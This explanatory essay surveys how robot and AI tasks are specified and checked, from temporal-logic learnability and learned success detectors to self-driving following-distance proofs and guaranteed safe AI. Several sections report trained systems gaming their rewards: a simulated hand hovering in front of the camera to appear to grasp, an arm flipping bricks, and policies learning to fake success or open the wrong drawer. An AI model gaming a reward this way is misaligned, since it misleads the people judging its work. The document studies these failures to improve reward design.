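In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove which temporal formulas can be learned with a standard guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a risk δ. In every environment of a given size, the algorithm must then, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps allowed for learning can't depend on the environment's unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues show that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies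 it. "Always clear of obstacles" and "eventually at the target" both fail this condition.

Their proof uses pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. In the simplest pair, an agent in a starting state has two actions. Each action usually leaves it where it is, but with probability p one of them leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, and the agent can't leave either. The two environments differ only in which action is the good one. An agent that has never left the starting state can only guess, and the chance that it has left after N steps is at most

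1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is about 63%. To be right with probability 95%, the agent needs at least log(0.1)/log(0.999) steps, or about 2,300. If p is one in a million, it needs about 2.3 million. Since p can be arbitrarily small and the agent doesn't know it, no number of steps chosen in advance is enough. The same pair works for both "eventually reach the good state" and "never reach the bad state".

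The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so a robot can still learn such a task well in practice. The difficulty comes from making success depend on an unlimited future, and it is not specific to temporal logic. Ordinary rewards averaged over an endless run also lack guarantees unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

### Deadlines, discounting and other remedies

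The most direct remedy is a deadline. For example, the designer can require the robot to reach the target within 500 steps and avoid collisions for the first 10,000. Small errors in the estimated risks then have only small effects, so experience becomes informative. If the risk of a collision were 0.001 per step or more, the robot would have less than a 5% chance of completing 3,000 steps without one. After 3,000 steps without a collision, a designer can therefore be fairly confident that a 100-step job will avoid collisions at least 90% of the time. However, the formula doesn't cover anything after the deadline, so a robot could satisfy it and still be heading straight for a shelf on its last step.

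Another common remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. Rewards far in the future then hardly matter, and algorithms with guarantees exist. But discounting can change which policy is best. In an example based on one from Jothimurugan and colleagues, a robot can try to squeeze through a gap, which gets it to the target half the time and leaves it permanently stuck otherwise, or wait at a door that has a 0.001 chance of opening at each step. Waiting satisfies "eventually at the target" with probability 1, compared with 0.5 for the gap. But if the robot earns 1 for every step it spends at the target and γ is 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 49.5 for the gap and about 8.9 for the door.

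With γ above about 0.999, the door would be worth more. The right γ therefore depends on how often the door opens, which the designer usually doesn't know, and for any fixed γ, a slow enough door reverses the ranking. But few warehouse managers would want a robot to wait 1,000 steps on average. "Eventually" allows any delay, so the discounted goal may be closer than the formula to what they want.

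Designers can also get a guarantee by assuming more about the environment. If they assume that every possible event has a probability of at least 0.001 per attempt, they can conclude that an event that hasn't occurred in 6,905 attempts is impossible, with less than a 0.1% chance of error. The guarantee holds only if the assumption is true. Finally, an algorithm can output a bound on how far its policy is from optimal after the available training. Yang and colleagues note that this bound may be worthless, because in the worst case it doesn't rule out that the policy always fails.

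### Results on simulated and real robots

In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) trained three simulated robots on several formulas, including the warehouse formula. Their method, ACQL, turns the formula into an automaton and works out, for each state of the automaton, which places would move the task forward and which conditions the robot must not violate. It then trains one network to estimate future reward and another to estimate how close the robot will come to breaking a safety condition. The robot takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those the second network predicts to be safe.

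These are the shares of test runs that satisfied the warehouse formula for all 1,000 steps:

| Simulated robot | ACQL | Separate policy for each subgoal | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point that moves on a plane | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Four-legged robot | 85% | 8.8% | 3.8% |

The reward machine encoded the same task as ACQL, so its low scores reflect how hard the task was to learn from rare rewards. When the robot ended up in the wrong place, ACQL learned more from the failure by relabelling the attempt as a successful trip to that place. Without this relabelling, ACQL's average success rate across four of the five tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

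The same team trained a policy for a robot arm to visit three positions in order without touching the wall or the table of a storage cabinet. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and the team then ran it on a real arm. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, which made the transfer much easier than it would be in a changing warehouse.

A robot that can follow one formula may not be able to follow another. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tested methods designed to handle formulas they weren't trained on. In environments with coloured zones, DeepLTL's success rate fell from 84% on familiar kinds of formula to 71% on new and more complex ones. The rate for LTL2Action, an older method, fell from 58% to 4%, while the rate for GenZ-LTL, the best method, fell from 98% to 96%.

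Robots violated safety rules more often on endless tasks. On the new formulas that a robot could complete, DeepLTL entered a forbidden zone in 13% of runs and GenZ-LTL in 1%. On endless tasks such as "keep returning to blue, follow every visit to blue with one to green, and never enter yellow or magenta", the rates were 32% and 5%. Longer runs give a robot more chances to make a mistake. Guo and colleagues attribute GenZ-LTL's lower rate to its treatment of safety as a separate constraint. The benchmark takes the robot's zone from the simulator's own record, so these figures exclude errors in recognising where the robot is.

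## Robot tasks judged from camera images

Temporal-logic formulas and reward machines work with facts such as "the cup is on the shelf". A simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can look these facts up. In a real kitchen, software has to estimate them from camera images and will sometimes be wrong. A goal that was exact in the simulator is then only as reliable as the robot's vision. Designers can also skip the list of facts and have a model judge from a recording whether the robot succeeded.

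### The labelling function

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the labelling function as

L: S × A × S → 2^AP

S is the set of possible situations, A is the set of actions, and AP is the list of facts that the specification mentions. The function takes the situation before an action, the action, and the situation afterwards, and returns the facts in AP that are true. If the list is "cup on shelf" and "cup broken", the function can return neither, either one, or both.

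On a real robot, sensors detect whether a goal has been met, and *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that they are seldom perfect. Suppose the goal is "eventually the cup is on the shelf", and the vision software wrongly reports the cup on the shelf in 1% of images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 100 images is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and one false report is enough for the goal to count as met. Requiring ten reports in a row would remove almost all independent errors, but it wouldn't help if the cup stood on a table in front of the shelf and looked as if it were on the shelf in every image.

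A robot can act in ways that allow for some uncertainty. In an example from *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an agent has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't always tell gold from cheaper minerals. If it trusts a false reading and leaves for the depot, it fails the task. A more careful agent might dig in several places first, so that it is more likely to be carrying some gold.

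### A flipped brick and an apparent grasp

Knowing every position perfectly doesn't help if the designer has written the wrong goal. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm almost never stacked the bricks by chance, so it learned nothing when only finished stacks were rewarded. They added smaller rewards for partial progress, such as 0.25 for lifting the brick 3 centimetres above the table, compared with 1 for a finished stack.

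While the team was designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on it. A point on the underside, for example, rises when the brick turns over, even if the arm never lifts it. In another version, the arm held the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The simulator reported every position correctly in both cases. After seeing the mistakes, the team could correct them, and its trained policies eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 tests.

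Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, relied on people's judgement instead of a hand-written reward. People watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices with the formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives the clips. If the totals are 3 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 88%. With about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

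People can judge only what the camera shows them. In a widely repeated example of this kind of training, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people judging it had the right goal but lacked evidence. A second camera would have exposed the trick, though more cameras wouldn't have fixed the brick reward. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training stops the robot from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, but more comparisons from the same camera wouldn't have revealed that the hand wasn't grasping the object.

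### Reward programs written by language models

Language models can now write programs like Popov's. In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 writes several reward programs for a task, and a simulated robot trains on each. The system scores the trained robots on the task and gives GPT-4 a summary of how training went, including how each part of the reward changed. GPT-4 then revises the most successful program, and the cycle repeats.

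The resulting rewards did at least as well as human-written ones on every task in one set of simulated robot tasks and on 15 of 20 in another, which tested skilled hand movements. Most of them correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards, so GPT-4 was doing more than reproducing what experts would have written. This difference also makes the rewards harder to judge by reading them.

This loop would probably have caught the brick-flipping reward, because an arm that flips bricks without stacking them would score zero. But somebody still has to define the score, and the loop will favour any program that exploits a mistake in that definition.

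Reward programs of this kind also depend on the simulator. A term such as "distance from the hand to the brick" is easy to calculate when the simulator supplies both positions. Popov and colleagues noted that finding the bricks on a real robot would require extra equipment. Designers can train a policy in simulation and then run it on a real robot without the reward, but they then have no automatic way to tell whether the robot's attempts succeed, or to train it further on them.

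*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robots. It mentions two other systems that write reward code, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards. A later system, CoRe, combines a code-based reward with a correction learned from the preferences of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The code can cover what a designer can state exactly, and the learned correction can cover some of the rest.

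### How well models recognise success

A vision-language model can also judge on its own whether the robot succeeded, given the instruction and a video of the attempt. The usual measure of how well it does this is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successful attempts it passes and the share of failed attempts it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors that judge robot tasks from camera images, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a detector on about 52,600 recordings and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar robots.

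| Test | Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot model that appeared in its training data | RoboJev | 95.2% |
| Labs and robots that did not appear in it | RoboJev | 78.2% |
| The same unfamiliar attempts | The model RoboJev started from | 79.4% |
| Average across FailBench sources | Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 13 | 77% |
| FailBench attempts at precise assembly | Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 13 | 60% |

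Extra training made RoboJev much better on a familiar robot and no better elsewhere. Similarly, all five detectors in FailBench that were trained to spot failures did slightly or clearly worse than the general models they came from. A developer who tests a detector only on the robot it was trained with will therefore expect too much of it in a new setting.

Plain accuracy can be even more misleading. The detector RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. Navasardyan and colleagues found that, on a balanced sample, RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes.

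Detectors did best when the outcome could be judged from which object had moved, and worst when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, and often found a doubt followed by the answer "success". In one case the robot had dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning described the apple as being in the bowl. Cropping the video to the relevant part raised Gemini's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, but accuracy on precise assembly remained close to chance.

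Sometimes a video doesn't show whether the robot did its task. Chen asked a person to label 200 clips that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and 65 were too ambiguous to judge. Liang and colleagues found that none of the 27 evaluators they tested could report that a camera view was inadequate. Most evaluators that compared pairs of images still reported progress when the views showed nothing relevant to the task.

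### Scoring an attempt while it is under way

Many reward models score progress throughout an attempt, which gives a robot more to learn from than a single judgment at the end. Liang and colleagues tested this kind of scoring on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best evaluators gave their highest final score to the most complete attempt at a task in at least three-quarters of cases, while a random choice would have picked it in fewer than half.

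The evaluators were much worse at noticing setbacks. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best overall score at telling progress from setbacks when it compared pairs of images, but it caught only about 36% of the moments when a robot lost progress, and about two-thirds of the setbacks it reported were false. In one video, a robot putting books away knocked over the whole shelf. Five of nine evaluators lowered their scores, while two ended up giving higher scores than before the shelf fell.

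A popular test of models that score a robot's progress from video doesn't show whether they can detect failure. It measures how closely the score follows elapsed time in successful videos, so a model that ignored the video and reported only elapsed time would get a perfect result. Putting an object in the wrong place was especially hard to detect, because the robot's movements look like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction.

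People also care about how a robot does a task. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human rankings of real attempts. The models' rankings matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, the robot was told to put down a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising the reward. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in robot datasets, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

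### When most attempts fail

A detector's error rates don't reveal how many of the attempts it passes are real successes. That also depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 5% of them. The detector passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures:

- Of the 50 successes, it passes 47.5 on average.
- Of the 950 failures, it also passes 47.5 on average.

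Half of the attempts it passes are therefore failures, even though its balanced accuracy is 95%. The same detector becomes more useful as the robot improves:

| Attempts that succeed | Passed attempts that are real successes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

RoboJev was 78.2% accurate on unfamiliar robots. If a detector with that accuracy was wrong equally often on successes and failures, and only 5% of attempts succeeded at the start, about 16% of the attempts the detector passed would be real successes.

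If the robot learns from the attempts that pass, half of the examples it copies are failures. If the developer uses the pass rate to measure progress, the robot appears to succeed 9.5% of the time, almost twice the true rate.

In reinforcement learning, random errors at these rates would weaken the reward only slightly. But suppose all 47.5 false passes come from one behaviour, such as putting the cup in front of the shelf where it looks right on camera. If training makes the passing attempts 20 times more common relative to the others, the result is:

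| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on the shelf | 5% | 34% |
| Cup only appears to be on the shelf | 4.75% | 34% |
| Other failures | 90.25% | 32% |
| Attempts the detector passes | 9.5% | 68% |

The robot has become much better at the task, but it has also learned to fake success as often as it succeeds. The developer sees a pass rate of 68%, twice the true success rate.

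### Training real robots on a learned reward

Learned rewards can work from a low starting point. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model to score attempts from 1 to 5. To make up for the shortage of failures, they paired videos of successes with instructions the robot had not carried out, and cut other videos short. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that the reward model had never encountered. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

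| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With only 20 trials, the gap between RoboReward and a person is uncertain, but the improvement over the starting policy is too large to be chance. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar gain. The success rate on four real tasks rose from about 30 to 90% within 200 attempts.

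Success rates don't show what happens in the remaining failures. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, looked at these in a task where a robot had to open the middle drawer and could open the upper one by mistake. They trained some policies in simulation on Robometer, a learned reward model, and others on the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer was open. They then tested the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row:

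| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate but nearly tripled the rate of wrong-drawer failures, an increase that a developer who tracked only successes would have missed. The two kinds of training differed by 14.2 percentage points in wrong-drawer failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

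Robometer also looked accurate beforehand. In the simulator, it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. In most failures, little happened, and Robometer's high overall accuracy came from recognising those.

Luo and colleagues explain the outcome with a standard result about training that penalises drift from the starting behaviour. At the optimum, the starting frequency of an attempt with reward r is multiplied by e^(r/β), and all frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Here the averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so the formula predicts that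 successes and wrong-drawer failures will both become more common, even though the failures score lower than the successes on average.

The second task was to stack a red cube when a similar cube stood nearby. They used the same reasoning to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. In the arrangement they predicted, training on Robometer raised the rate at which the robot stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the other two, this error disappeared.

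### Repairing the reward

One fix in *CriticHack* combines the simulator's exact object positions with Robometer, the learned judge. After each attempt, a program resets every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score them. An attempt that opened only the wrong drawer then looks as if nothing happened, and the average score for such failures falls from 0.61 to 0.19. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the right drawer in 18.3% of trials and failed by opening the wrong one in 10.8%.

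That is about as good as training on the simulator's own record, which is simpler when a designer can state success exactly. The repair should help more with goals such as "fold the towel neatly", where the simulator records every position but nobody has an exact rule for success. It can't correct a judge that misreads the object the instruction does mention.

Extra cameras can help when the problem is a missing view. Liang and colleagues tested five evaluators that accept images from several cameras as separate inputs. All five did better with a poor main view and two other cameras than with one good view alone.

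Luo and colleagues also recommend a check before training. The developer runs the untrained policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compares the average reward for each group. The check predicted the direction of the result in all nine of their studies, though in two they made the prediction after training. It needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, so a person could label them from video when no simulator record exists. The labeller has to know which failures to look for and needs a camera angle that shows them.

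## Safety proofs about the physical world: car following distance and guaranteed safe AI

A proof about software, such as the round-trip theorem for lean-zip, relates a program's output to its input. A proof that a self-driving car won't hit the car in front also depends on assumptions about how cars move, how hard they brake and what other drivers might do. If those assumptions are wrong, the cars can collide even though the proof is valid. Some researchers still hope to extend such proofs from single driving rules to powerful AI systems.

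### Deriving a safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and doubted that test driving could ever show that a car was safe enough. They estimated that a human driver has about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per hour, and argued that the public would expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which engineers would have to repeat after any change to the planning software.

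RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. No rule can keep a car out of every accident, because a car surrounded by others can't stop them from hitting it. RSS has five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way unless others give it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

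The first rule requires a gap long enough for the rear car to stop even if the front car brakes suddenly. The calculation uses these quantities:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the most the front car might brake.

In the worst case, the rear car is speeding up when the front car starts to brake. During the response time it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2b), so the rear car needs another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2b) to stop. The front car moves forward v_f²/(2B) before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room. The safe distance is therefore

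d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²:

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, response time | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 10.4 m |
| Rear car, braking | 21.5² / (2 × 4) | 57.8 m |
| Front car, braking (subtracted) | 20² / (2 × 8) | 25.0 m |
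| Safe distance | 10.4 + 57.8 − 25.0 | 43.2 m |

The formula compares only where the cars stop, but that is enough to rule out an earlier collision. The front car brakes harder than the rear one, so once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, and the gap can only shrink. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

### From a distance to a proof

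The formula describes one emergency stop, but the proof has to cover a drive of any length. A car can't hit the one in front without first coming closer than the safe distance. Once the gap is too short, RSS allows the car to accelerate at no more than a during the response time, then requires it to brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

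The formula guarantees that no collision happens during this response. Afterwards the car is either at a safe distance or standing still, so the same argument applies the next time it gets too close. A car with several others around it can work out the limit for each one and obey the strictest.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this part of RSS by machine. It models the cars in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and proves that cars following the rule along a lane don't collide. It then converts the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. It also derives monitors from the model that measure how closely simulated cars match the model's assumptions.

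The proof works for any values of the parameters that keep b below B, but somebody has to choose them. These are the results of changing one value at a time:

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The rear car promises to brake at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 63 m |
| The front car might stop instantly | 68 m |

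The rear car can't detect how good the front car's brakes are. If B is 8 and the front car brakes at 10, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. Setting B very high avoids this, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that cars would then drive so defensively that traffic couldn't flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. No proof can determine the right values, because they depend on how much risk people will accept in return for faster traffic.

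### A misread speed

The formula also assumes that the front car's speed is known. On the road, sensors have to estimate it, so the proof depends on the sensors much as a robot's formula depends on its labelling function.

Suppose the sensors report that the front car is going 20 m/s when it is really going 15. At 15 m/s it can stop in 14 metres instead of 25, so the rear car needs a gap of about 54 metres. It keeps only 43, the right distance for the reported speed. If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does only the minimum that the rule requires, the rear car will hit it at about 34 km/h, even though the proof contains no mistake.

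Engineers can allow for sensor errors if they know how large the errors can be. If the reading of the front car's speed is never more than 1 m/s too high, the car can assume the front car is doing 19 m/s and keep a gap of about 46 metres. To allow for an error of 5 m/s, it would have to keep 54 metres all the time. But the limit on the error comes from testing the sensors, so the guarantee depends on those tests.

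Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem. They propose that at least two independent systems detect each object, and estimate that engineers could validate the sensing with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. As with two proof checkers, the second system helps only to the extent that it fails in different situations from the first. Fog, for example, could impair both a camera and a laser scanner.

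### What a distance rule leaves out

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars of Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, from the state's freeways. The case illustrates a kind of requirement that rules about the distance between cars don't cover. Waymo is not connected with Mobileye, and the case isn't evidence about how well RSS works.

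According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. A separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. These entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective steps after similar incidents in May.

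Waymo then paused all its freeway rides. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued.

A car can keep a safe distance from every other vehicle and still drive into a closed lane where people are working. A designer could add the rule "never enter a closed lane", which is as easy to write in temporal logic as "always clear of obstacles", but recognising a closure is hard. It might consist of cones, flares, a parked truck or a worker waving a flag, and the layout differs from site to site. A police traffic break moves along the road and has no marked boundary.

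Waymo's own published analyses cover well over 100 million driverless miles and show far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. This good overall record is consistent with the DMV's order, because an average over all those miles is a poor measure of safety in a rare and dangerous situation such as a construction closure at night.

The mileage is a small fraction of the 30 billion miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought necessary to establish their target for fatal accidents, but it is more than enough to measure injury crashes, which are far more common. It also reflects everything that happened on the road, including situations that nobody had thought to write a rule about. A proof, by contrast, covers only the cases within its model, but it covers all of them, however rare.

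### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI systems to provide the kind of safety evidence that society expects for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that testing can't do this alone, because testers may miss a serious failure, and because people or other AI systems may go looking for one. Their proposal has three components:

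- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The evidence can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

RSS is a small example of guaranteed safe AI. Its world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking, its specification is that the gap never closes, and its verifier is the proof. The AI that drives the car can be a neural network nobody understands, as long as it obeys the rule.

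Each component comes in levels, according to how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Component | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none. 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people wrote. 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics. 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
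| Specification (0–7) | 0: none. 1: the intuitions of human judges. 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: formal rules for a few properties that are easy to state. 4: formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts. 5: formal rules that AI writes and people audit | 6: handwritten formal rules for broad safety properties. 7: everything people might want in any situation |
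| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no guarantee. 1–3: increasingly systematic tests | 4–5: automated searches for failures. 6–7: searches that would cover every case if they ran forever | 8: a search that also measures how much it has left to cover. 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. The following-distance rule has a Level 3 specification, and its proof is short enough for Level 10. But a high level for one component can't make up for a fault in another, so the Level 10 proof didn't protect the car that misread a speed.

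People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of actions a person might take, without estimating how likely each one is, and proving that the system is safe under all of them. RSS does this when it assumes the front car may brake at any rate up to B. A wider set makes the guarantee more reliable and the system more cautious, as the 68-metre gap showed.

Specifications can also be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, so nobody can write a full specification for pedestrian-detection software. But designers can define a collision between the car and a pedestrian, and use that definition in a specification for the car.

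Their own sketch of a self-driving car covers much more than following distance. Its specification is a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. The world model covers a set of driving scenarios, including the weather, the other road users and the car's own parts. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with fewer rules to satisfy and weaker assumptions about the road. In a case like the Route 101 closure, such a car might only need to detect that the scene matched none of its scenarios and then slow down or stop safely, without interpreting the cones. Detecting the mismatch again depends on sensors and learned models, which can miss it.

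### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this approach won't provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near future. His main example is self-driving cars. Companies have spent heavily on them and lives depend on them, but none comes with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers can only prove things about simplified models of the car and the road.

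Dickson also discusses the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs wouldn't make its software fail, but this didn't guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

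Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dickson argues that to prove a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. One of the most advanced cell simulations, from 2022, covered 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and says that such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

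A reader's comment on Dickson's post objects that the proposal includes much narrower goals. Dalrymple and colleagues list several, such as a computer that only people with the right credentials can log in to, AI hardware that works only in a permitted area, and a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain known pathogens. The synthesiser could compare each order with a list, without a model of the human body. The comment answers Dickson well for the pathogens on the list, but a list doesn't help with a new virus, which is the danger Dickson emphasises. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope to limit the risk from sequences in general.

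Another reply is that a guarantee doesn't have to promise zero failures. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British government programme based on these ideas, points out that the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dickson considers probability estimates much less useful, since few people would be satisfied with a machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time.

The value of a probabilistic guarantee depends on how small the probability is and how anyone knows it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least

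(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a car's world model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each second. The guarantee then has a 99.6% chance of holding for an hour, but only about a 3% chance of holding for 1,000 hours. To match the RSS target of one fatal accident in a billion hours by this formula, the chance of error, ε, would have to be about one in 3.6 trillion per second. Most errors in the model wouldn't cause a crash, so the real risk would be lower. Even so, engineers would need evidence that the error rate is very small, and collecting it by driving would bring back the problem that the proof was supposed to solve. They would have to combine tests of separate parts with good reasons to believe that the parts fail independently.

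Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can adjust it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. Their better argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. Test results, for example, apply only if future conditions resemble the test. A world model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so people can examine them and monitors can check some of them.

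### Whether anyone can specify harm

Harm has no exact definition, unlike following distance. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. The designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a neural network's beliefs. A measurable stand-in for harm might work well at first but fail once a powerful system optimises against it.

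Dickson raises the same difficulty with misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with the wrong date, so checking the photograph alone cannot establish whether it is misinformation.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, replied to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes the approach as suited to AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone could build a model that safely covers all the ways people might react to such a system. A model of drivers can assume a limit on how hard they brake, but there is no obvious equivalent for conversation. A model that allowed every possible reaction would rule out almost any message, just as assuming that the front car can stop instantly makes normal traffic impossible. These guarantees are therefore more realistic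 where an AI system's output is a design, a schedule or a control signal than where it talks freely with people.

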